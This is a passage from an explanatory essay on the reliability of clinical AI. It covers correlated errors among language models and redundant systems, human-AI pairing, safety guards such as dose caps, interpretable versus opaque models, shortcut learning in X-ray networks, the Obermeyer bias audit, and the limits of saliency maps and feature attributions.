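The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Such a pair would do even better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

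It is difficult to show that a particular pair has this advantage. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. For example, a company might test two systems on the same 30,000 patients and find no errors. By the rule of three, the test rules out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 for each system, and the same limit applies to joint errors. If the company multiplied the two rates to claim that both systems will err together on fewer than 1 patient in 100 million, it would be assuming that their errors are independent, which the test has not shown.

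### Shared errors among language models

Much of the recent evidence on neural networks comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 such models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

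Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that bought the two best models might therefore get two that fail on the same patients. Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

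Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. No vote among the models could have solved these, since a vote can only select an answer that some model has given. Chen estimated from the correlations between pairs of models that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 per cent of problems. Checking systems two at a time can therefore make a large group look safer than it is, though 17 failures are too few to measure the gap precisely.

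Adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. The formula for patients clustered within hospitals applies here too, so 30 models' answers are worth about

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.591, or about 1.7. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would count correct answers as shared errors.

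Difficult questions explain much of the overlap in errors, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that a statistical model based only on case difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Companies also train their models on overlapping public text, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendors' names as weak evidence of independence. Inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others.

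Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what a researcher counts as independence. A researcher who expects every model to struggle with hard questions will find less excess agreement. This baseline matters for finding the cause of shared errors, but a patient suffers the same harm whether two systems fail because they share training data or because the case is hard.

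The medical evidence is more mixed. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a test of seven leading AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. Pairs of systems both succeeded or both failed 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 66.8 per cent expected if their failures were independent. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. None expressed doubt or asked for a better image on the cases they failed. Because the cases were unusually hard, the test cannot show how often systems would fail together in routine work.

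Giving every system the same information can strengthen agreement on a wrong answer. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 169 radiology questions, first with the questions alone and then with an identical report of relevant evidence. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74 to 81 per cent. But on 11 questions, the models agreed more after receiving the report, and the majority was wrong. Similarly, the second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case knew what the first had concluded.

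Programs that read mammograms seem to overlap less. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) reports that the best entry in a competition for such programs found 48.6 per cent of cancers. Combining the best three raised this to 60.7 per cent, and combining the best ten to 67.8 per cent, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists. The programs had high thresholds for raising an alarm, and they responded to different image features.

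In clinical genetics, *CGBench* (2025) found that language models often gave wrong answers that differed from each other, which makes errors easier to notice. This advantage disappears for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has sepsis, because two wrong answers are always the same.

### What it costs to wait for agreement

Even if two systems made independent errors, a hospital using both would have to choose between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and each system detects 80 per cent of those cases but also flags 10 per cent of healthy patients.

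| When staff act | Sick patients found | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone raises an alarm | 80 | 20 | 990 |
| Both systems raise an alarm | 64 | 36 | 99 |
| Either system raises an alarm | 96 | 4 | 1,881 |

Requiring the systems to agree before raising an alarm removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed patients. When the systems' errors are correlated, both combined rules give results closer to those of one system alone.

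Wenger's rule works best where doing nothing is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps, and the programs disconnected if their results differed, because the crew could land safely by other means. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that no such safe state was available. Suspected sepsis is closer to that case, since delay can be fatal. An arrest is more like the railway, because police can usually keep investigating while two systems give different results, although an offender may remain free in the meantime.

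Requiring a second face recognition system to agree might not have protected Angela Lipps, however, because that system might also have matched the photograph on the fake card to her.

A majority vote avoids deadlock but may choose badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority did not always choose it. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) recommends a more modest use of several models, in which disagreements form a queue for human review and agreement "cannot close a case".

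When two opinions conflict, reviewers need some basis for choosing between them. Radiologists at a consensus meeting can point to the part of the image that worried them. But if one opaque system gives a patient a sepsis score of 40 and another gives 12, the doctor has to assess the patient from scratch. A hospital that installs two systems to save staff time must therefore reserve some of that time for resolving their disagreements.

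### Pairing a machine with a person

People and neural networks learn in different ways, so comparing them is a natural way to test the idea that different methods fail on different cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in South Korean women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists and an AI system both detected 205 of them on mammograms. The AI alone detected 66, radiologists alone detected 38, and neither detected 145.

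Radiologists missed 211 cancers in all and the AI missed 183. If the misses had been independent, about

211 × 183 / 454 ≈ 85

cancers would have escaped both. The actual number was 1.7 times as high, so the covariance was positive, perhaps because some tumours hardly show on a mammogram. Pairing them still helped. Acting on either warning would have found 68 per cent of the cancers, compared with 54 per cent for radiologists alone. Acting only on agreement would have found 45 per cent, fewer than radiologists found without any AI. These figures leave out the cost in false alarms, because every woman in the comparison had cancer.

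*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives another sign that people and machines find different tumours. At one setting, an AI system and the first human reader each detected 1,301 of 2,041 cancers. But the AI flagged 139 of the 562 that doctors diagnosed only after the screening, while the first reader flagged 39. The first reader did better on the remaining cancers, but human screening had caught all of these, so the comparison favours people. Two human readers together detected 73.9 per cent of the cancers, and screening that included the AI detected 74.6 or 76.2 per cent, depending on the AI's setting.

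Adding a machine also creates work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a study in which an AI system, set to raise few false alarms, detected nearly a quarter of the cancers that two human readers had missed. A more sensitive setting would have found more, but it would also have led to more recalls or cases for arbitration. The Swedish MASAI trial is better evidence that pairing radiologists with AI can work in practice, because it followed women whose radiologists actually used the AI.

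A hospital could use the paired-error audit proposed in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which gives the same cases to its own clinicians and the model and counts how often both are wrong. The hospital would need to know the correct answer for each case and repeat the audit after every update. Current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require this comparison. The clinicians should also judge each case before they see the model's output, because automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough checking, could keep their opinions from being independent.

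### Simple limits around an opaque system

A second system can guard the first without solving the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, recommend putting a simple guard around a component that nobody can fully verify. In their example, a neural network may plan a self-driving car's route and interpret its camera images, while a separate automatic emergency braking program uses radar and the physics of braking to stop the car before it hits something. Engineers can verify this program for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour, without understanding the network.

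A cap on drug doses would work in much the same way. Suppose a network recommends doses of a drug whose safe maximum is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A program of a few lines multiplies the patient's weight in kilograms by five and blocks any larger dose. For a 70-kilogram patient, it blocks any dose above 350 milligrams, however the network arrived at it. Unlike a test on 30,000 patients, the cap also covers situations nobody thought to test.

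The guarantee depends on an accurate weight in the record. If a nurse enters the same patient's weight in pounds, 154, the cap rises to 770 milligrams. The guard therefore needs reliable data, preferably from a different source than the network uses. It also cannot detect a dose that is too low or a drug the patient should not have.

Guards can cause harm. Emergency braking may stop a car for an empty cardboard box and cause a collision from behind. A dose cap may block a large dose that a specialist chose deliberately. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate system that reacts earlier and more gently, so that the emergency guard rarely has to act. This system may use machine learning, because the guard remains as a last defence. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much protection using diverse systems adds in a particular case.

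Such limits suit actions with a known dangerous range, such as giving a drug or driving towards an obstacle. No short formula can establish whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer or whether two photographs show the same person. Where a limit is possible, it controls errors without requiring any insight into the network, but it deserves trust only because engineers can read and check the limit's own logic.

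## What does a readable model reveal that testing misses, and what does it cost?

A dose cap is easy to check because it is one multiplication. Some prediction models are also simple enough for a person to read how they compute each output. These are called interpretable models, and much of the debate about their value in medicine goes back to a 1990s study of pneumonia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

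In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

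It did so because of a third method, which was less accurate but produced written rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the prediction might have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

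The networks had trained on the same kind of data, so the team assumed that they had learned the same asthma pattern. It knew of several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might score pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression had the asthma flaw too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one coefficient.

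The team therefore found the flaw by reading one model and applied the lesson to another. A hospital could do the same today by training a readable model on the data used to train an opaque one and looking for suspicious patterns. But this would not show that the opaque model had no other flaws.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia records with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with interactions:

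log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can view each one as a separate graph. If the average risk is 10 per cent, the constant is about −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the predicted risk to about 14 per cent, while being under 50 subtracts 0.27 and lowers it to about 8 per cent.

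The model had 56 terms, and the one for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which researchers had not noticed in the original study. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate looked odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

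An expert can delete a suspicious term or redraw its graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and calls this conservative because their true risk may be above average. Another edit, which smooths out a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87, is harder to justify from the graph alone. Caruana and colleagues saw a similar jump and thought it might be an artefact or might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. If doctors do treat them differently, smoothing the curve would hide a real problem with care.

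### Why the test set did not expose the flaw

Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Testing on separate patients shows whether a model has merely memorised its training data. But both groups had received the same kind of care. The asthmatic patients in the test set had usually gone to intensive care too, so their low risk scores were accurate.

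The model estimated

P(death | the patient's features, usual care),

but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know

P(death | the patient's features, sent home).

The records contained little information about how likely asthmatic patients were to die without intensive care, because doctors rarely sent them home. If 5 per cent of them die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die without it, a model that predicts 5 per cent will do better on the test than one that predicts 25 per cent, although the doctor needs the second figure. Correcting the asthma term would therefore tend to worsen the model's test results.

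A larger test set would have the same problem, and so would a test at another hospital that treated asthmatic patients the same way. The "shadow deployment" described in the FDA's discussion paper would not help either, because doctors would keep sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, and their survival would seem to confirm the low scores. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) makes the same point about the newer model, which was very accurate on the test set but would probably fail for an asthmatic patient who had not received treatment. It suggests adding treatment as a feature and retraining the model.

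A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could reveal the danger only after some patients had died, and it might not reveal it even then. If 300 of the 10,000 patients in the model's group had asthma, sending them home would cause 60 extra deaths at the death rates above. If better decisions about everyone else prevented 100 deaths, the group would still have 40 fewer deaths overall, and the trial would look like a success. The researchers would discover the harm only if they looked at asthmatic patients separately.

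### London's reply

London, who defends opaque systems on the grounds that medicine already relies on treatments nobody understands, argues instead that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care. A hospital could use such a model to find patients who need more care than they now receive. He also holds that a system should perform only the tasks on which it has passed its tests, which would rule out using this model to decide who needs less care.

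He also points out that treatment affected the outcomes of all patients, not just those with asthma. Correcting the asthma term does not make the model predict what would happen without treatment, because the other terms reflect doctors' decisions too. An expert who reads the model will correct the terms that look wrong and leave any that are wrong but look plausible. Caruana and colleagues accept part of this, warning that their graphs show correlations and that some would change if they added or removed other features.

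This is a good argument against trusting a model just because its terms look sensible. But London's rule works only if somebody notices that the planned use differs from the validated one. The pneumonia researchers wanted to use predictions to guide admissions, and they noticed the difference because of the asthma rule. They could in principle have found it by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. Reading the asthma rule showed them more quickly that they needed to ask, and it put no patients at risk.

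### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A neural network that reads X-rays has no list of terms for a doctor to inspect. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined such networks using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 per cent of those from a hospital system in Indiana.

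A network trained on the New York and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each of its own sources, at 0.805 for New York and 0.733 for the NIH. Much of its apparent skill came from telling the two sources apart. Ranking patients only by which of the two hospitals they came from, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

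Zech and colleagues then showed that networks could identify the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the New York and NIH images. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted the small metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. But the networks could also identify the source from most other regions of the image.

To test whether networks would use this, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. When both had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from New York, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but the direction of the change is clear.

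DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a more extreme form of the same problem. Researchers developing COVID-19 detectors had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. A network could then tell positive from negative images by any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, and the networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

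The team looked for the cause only after this. Heat maps highlighted left and right markers, image edges and other areas that radiologists do not normally use to detect COVID-19. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features extracted by a network, had the same problem.

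In both studies, testing at another site revealed a problem, and inspection helped to identify it. An error check alone would have been enough to reject the COVID-19 detectors, but a developer who wanted to repair them would have needed to know about the markers. Few patients were probably at risk, since DeGrave said that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington department where the team worked (Allen School, 2021).

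Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both collections. If men were more likely to test positive everywhere, a network could gain accuracy by detecting sex instead of disease, and a test elsewhere would not expose it. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which a network might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who had not yet been treated. As with asthma, the data contain the effects of treatment, and a test on similar data cannot separate them from the disease.

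### A bias that showed in the outcomes

Researchers discovered one of the best-known biases in medical software by comparing patients' health with the scores an algorithm gave them. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

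The full paper, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The programme automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and his co-authors tested whether

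E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black],

where R is the risk score and Y is the patient's actual health. If the equation holds, the same score means the same thing for both groups. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This is an outcome audit, and it found a bias that a reader of the algorithm's terms could easily have missed. High past spending is a plausible sign of poor health, so a term for it would not look suspicious. The audit succeeded because the researchers used health as the ground truth. If they had used the cost of care, the scores would have looked much fairer, because the algorithm was built to predict cost. An outcome audit can repeat a developer's mistake if it uses the developer's measure of success.

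The explanation also required unusual access. The team had the algorithm's inputs and outputs and knew what it was designed to predict, which outside researchers usually have to guess. One line of documentation saying that the score predicts cost would have given a critical reader the same clue. Kroll wants developers to keep this kind of design record, which requires no insight into the algorithm's calculations. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health.

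### A race term that anyone could read

For decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that included race. The 2009 version calculated an estimate from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, then multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This could affect access to a transplant, because patients generally had to score 20 or lower to start building up waiting time. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, while a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test had an estimate of about 21 and did not qualify.

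The race term was published openly in medical journals, and an older equation from 1999 had a similar one. But a task force of American kidney specialists did not recommend an equation without race until 2021. The developers had included the term because Black participants in their studies had, on average, better kidney function than white participants with the same creatinine level. Critics objected that race is a poor stand-in for whatever biological differences explain this, and that the adjustment could delay treatment.

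Doctors could therefore read the equation and still disagree about whether the term belonged in it. Resolving the disagreement required measurements of actual kidney function and a judgement about which errors were more acceptable. The replacement equation tends to underestimate kidney function somewhat in Black patients and overestimate it in others, errors that could be found only with outcome data.

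People may also stop reading a formula once a machine calculates it for them. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, discuss the QT interval, a measurement from a heart trace that helps doctors judge the risk of a dangerous rhythm. The interval shortens as the heart beats faster, so doctors need to correct for heart rate, and several formulas do this. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, while Fridericia's uses the cube root. For an interval of 360 milliseconds at 100 beats a minute (0.6 seconds between beats), they give

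360 / √0.6 ≈ 465 and 360 / ∛0.6 ≈ 427.

Doctors often treat a value above 450 in a man as prolonged, so the choice of formula can decide whether he receives a drug. Any medical student could understand either formula, but Mangalam and Kiyono say clinicians often accept the number on the machine without knowing which formula produced it.

A readable model lets someone with the right knowledge object to a particular step before the model harms anyone. But such a person may never look, and their objection may be wrong. Readability also does not show whether the model is predicting the right thing, since a readable model can still predict healthcare costs when a hospital wants to know how ill patients are.

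### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can often provide these benefits without any loss of accuracy. She would prohibit opaque models in high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is equally accurate, according to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023).

Rudin's argument draws on an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001. Many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible:

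error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε.

If many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple, and a hospital that chooses a complicated one gains no accuracy. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because all the accurate models could be complicated. *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, Jessica's post on a statistics blog, discusses a practical check in which a developer fits several types of model to the same data. If they all perform about equally well, an accurate readable model probably exists.

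Caruana and colleagues' results pass this check. The researchers compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on the larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Readable in form? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
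| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise terms was the most accurate for pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other task. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that it matched the best neural networks from the original pneumonia study. The researchers in the 1990s had to give up accuracy to get a readable model, but twenty years later this was no longer necessary.

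A model that is readable in form can still be too long to read. The model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than going through them all. This can help a doctor understand a particular score, but a dangerous term could easily go unnoticed among the thousands of others.

The Rashomon effect also explains why testing a model cannot always replace reading it. Two models with the same error rate may rely on different features, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. An expert who can read both may see that one depends on something that will change at the next hospital. Rudin adds that reading a model can improve accuracy, because developers can find faults in the data and correct them in the next version. The missing heart rates in the pneumonia records are one such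 fault.

### COMPAS and a short list of rules

The best-known example of Rudin's argument involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, while a simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent.

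Rudin and her colleagues used records from the same county to produce a rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- any age with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check in seconds whether the court has applied the rules correctly. A defence lawyer can also see that a 19-year-old man with no record counts as high-risk because of his age and sex, and can argue that this is unfair.

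The comparison shows that the courts gained no measurable accuracy from the secret tool. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, since COMPAS may be a fairly simple undisclosed formula. Also, no tool predicts reoffending well. About 45 per cent of the defendants reoffended within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. Simple models may match complicated ones here because the records contain little useful information. Even with equal accuracy, the tools may flag different people, in which case some defendants would do better under one than under the other.

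### Where opaque models are more accurate

Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular records, where each column has its own meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Other work from 2025 suggests that opaque models may be starting to outperform readable ones on small tables. Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables that can make predictions about a new table within seconds. It outperformed earlier methods, including boosted trees, on data sets with up to 10,000 rows. Many hospital data sets are that small. An average advantage across benchmarks may not matter for a particular hospital, but it means that developers have to compare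 readable and opaque models again as methods improve.

The benefit of a less readable model is hard to judge from a change in practice. Epic's second sepsis model did better than its first, but without a readable model trained on the same data, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the switch to boosted trees.

Images are different because a single pixel has no medical meaning. A short formula based on pixel values cannot identify a tumour that may appear anywhere in a mammogram and in many shapes. Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin and her co-author Joanna Radin cite several studies in which researchers built interpretable constraints into image networks without losing much accuracy. For example, a network may have to base its output on how closely parts of an image resemble stored examples. Such a network is only partly readable, because a radiologist can see which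 examples it used but not necessarily why it rated two patches as similar.

The gap between readable and opaque models is widest for free text. The language models behind systems such as MAI-DxO can interpret a patient's own account, ask a relevant question and suggest a test. No rule list or additive model can do anything comparable. A developer can still use a readable model for part of the job. For instance, a language model could extract symptoms from a doctor's notes and pass them to a short scoring formula. The doctor could check the formula and compare the extracted symptoms with the notes, but omissions would be harder to notice.

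### Can a less accurate model lead to better care?

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a readable model may be better for patients even when it is less accurate, because a prediction helps only if a doctor acts on it appropriately. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake are especially prone to this. It is also more common when users find the algorithm opaque.

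Suppose doctors working alone would miss sepsis in 100 patients. An opaque model flags 90 of them, but doctors act on only half of its warnings, so 45 patients get treatment. A readable model flags 80, and doctors act on 70 per cent of its warnings because they can see what triggered each one. This means 56 patients get treatment, even though the model is less accurate.

These numbers are invented, and the opaque model would do better with different ones. If doctors acted on 65 per cent of its warnings, about 58 patients would get treatment. Doctors might also accept a readable model's mistakes more readily because its terms look reasonable.

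Hatherley and colleagues also argue that if doctors prefer readable models, developers have a reason to build them even if the preference is a prejudice, because an unused model helps nobody. But doctors' preferences can change with experience, and patients may not share them. A citizens' jury study cited by Hatherley and colleagues found that people were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who used an opaque system found more cancers than those who worked without it.

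London, who puts accuracy first, disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues less than it might seem. He would accept a simpler model if concrete evidence showed that it benefited patients in other ways, and they accept that opaque systems could greatly benefit medicine. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models could randomly assign wards to one or the other and compare how many patients received timely treatment and how many died. The results would include the effect of doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice, which the models' AUCs leave out.

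## Do explanations of a black box help people catch its errors?

A hospital with an opaque model can still get a post-hoc explanation of each output, either from a separate method or from the model itself. The explanation could help a doctor notice a mistake if it accurately describes what the model did and the doctor uses it well.

### How the main methods work

**Heat maps**, or saliency maps, take several forms. The simplest colours each pixel xᵢ according to how much the output S changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter:

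∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the network computes S = 2x₁ − 0.1x₂. The map colours the first pixel strongly and the second faintly, because the same change in brightness changes S 20 times as much in the first pixel as in the second. In a real network, the numbers corresponding to 2 and −0.1 hold only for small changes to that particular image.

**Feature attributions** estimate how much each item in a record contributed to the output. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the record and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For one patient, the formula might add about 5 points to the sepsis score for an extra degree of fever, but the figure could be quite different for another patient.

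SHAP, another attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a typical patient has a sepsis score of 10. A fever alone raises the score to 16, low blood pressure alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 40. The credit each one gets depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages the credit over the possible orders.

| Order | Points added by fever | Points added by low blood pressure |
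|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 6 | 24 |
| Low blood pressure first | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 13 | 17 |

The averages add up to 30, the difference between this patient's score and the typical one. With 20 items there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually tries only a sample of them.

**Counterfactuals** describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. They use the same test as rerunning a model with one entry changed. If the alert threshold is 30, the patient above would not have triggered an alert with typical blood pressure, because the score would have been 16. But a typical temperature would also have prevented the alert, so the software has to choose which fact to report. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) add in *To explain or not to explain?* that useful counterfactuals can be hard to find and take a lot of computing.

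These methods can give different figures for the same patient and all be correct. SHAP attributes 13 points to the fever, but removing the fever from the record would lower the score by 20. Neither figure predicts what would happen if a nurse brought the fever down with paracetamol, because the infection would still be there.

### Testing heat maps on networks that have learned nothing

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed with two tests that people cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation.

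In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the heat map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. Maps from the basic gradient method and the popular Grad-CAM method did change. Maps from two others, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, although the map's underlying numbers had changed a great deal.

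For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked like a sensible explanation. They point out that an explanation that stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The methods that failed produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

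Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from a newer kind of image model changed considerably when researchers randomized its weights. But passing only shows that a map depends on the network, and the map could still be misleading about which parts of the image mattered.

### Knowing where a network looked

Even a faithful heat map shows only where the important pixels are. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues made this objection in 2021, and *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) develops it. If a map highlights a kidney, a doctor naturally assumes that the network has recognised a kidney, but it may be responding to some other pattern in the same place. *Semantic match* uses an example from Cynthia Rudin, in which a network's map for "Siberian husky" highlights a dog's snout and paw, and its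 map for "transverse flute" on the same picture looks almost identical.

Cinà and colleagues think this problem mostly concerns images. Unlike a pixel, systolic blood pressure has a meaning that the doctor already knows, however the model uses it. If an attribution method marks blood pressure as the main reason for a high risk score, a doctor who knows that a drug is causing the abnormal value can discount the score. Amsterdam University Medical Center has used a system that displays such attributions for patients leaving intensive care. Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, the company behind the system. Doctors still have to trust that the method has correctly estimated how important each variable was to the score.

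For images, Cinà and colleagues suggest a way to check an interpretation of a map. Someone who thinks a map highlights an animal's tail would collect other pictures that produce similar maps and see whether those maps all highlight tails, then collect pictures with tails and see whether their maps are similar. This would take a lot of work for each visual feature, and they describe it only in outline.

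Heat maps also do poorly at the simpler task of locating signs of disease. A 2022 study compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays, covering ten conditions. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than the radiologists. The errors could come from the maps or from the networks they explain. If a network had detected pneumonia from a metal marker, a faithful map would highlight the marker and score badly.

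### Ersatz understanding

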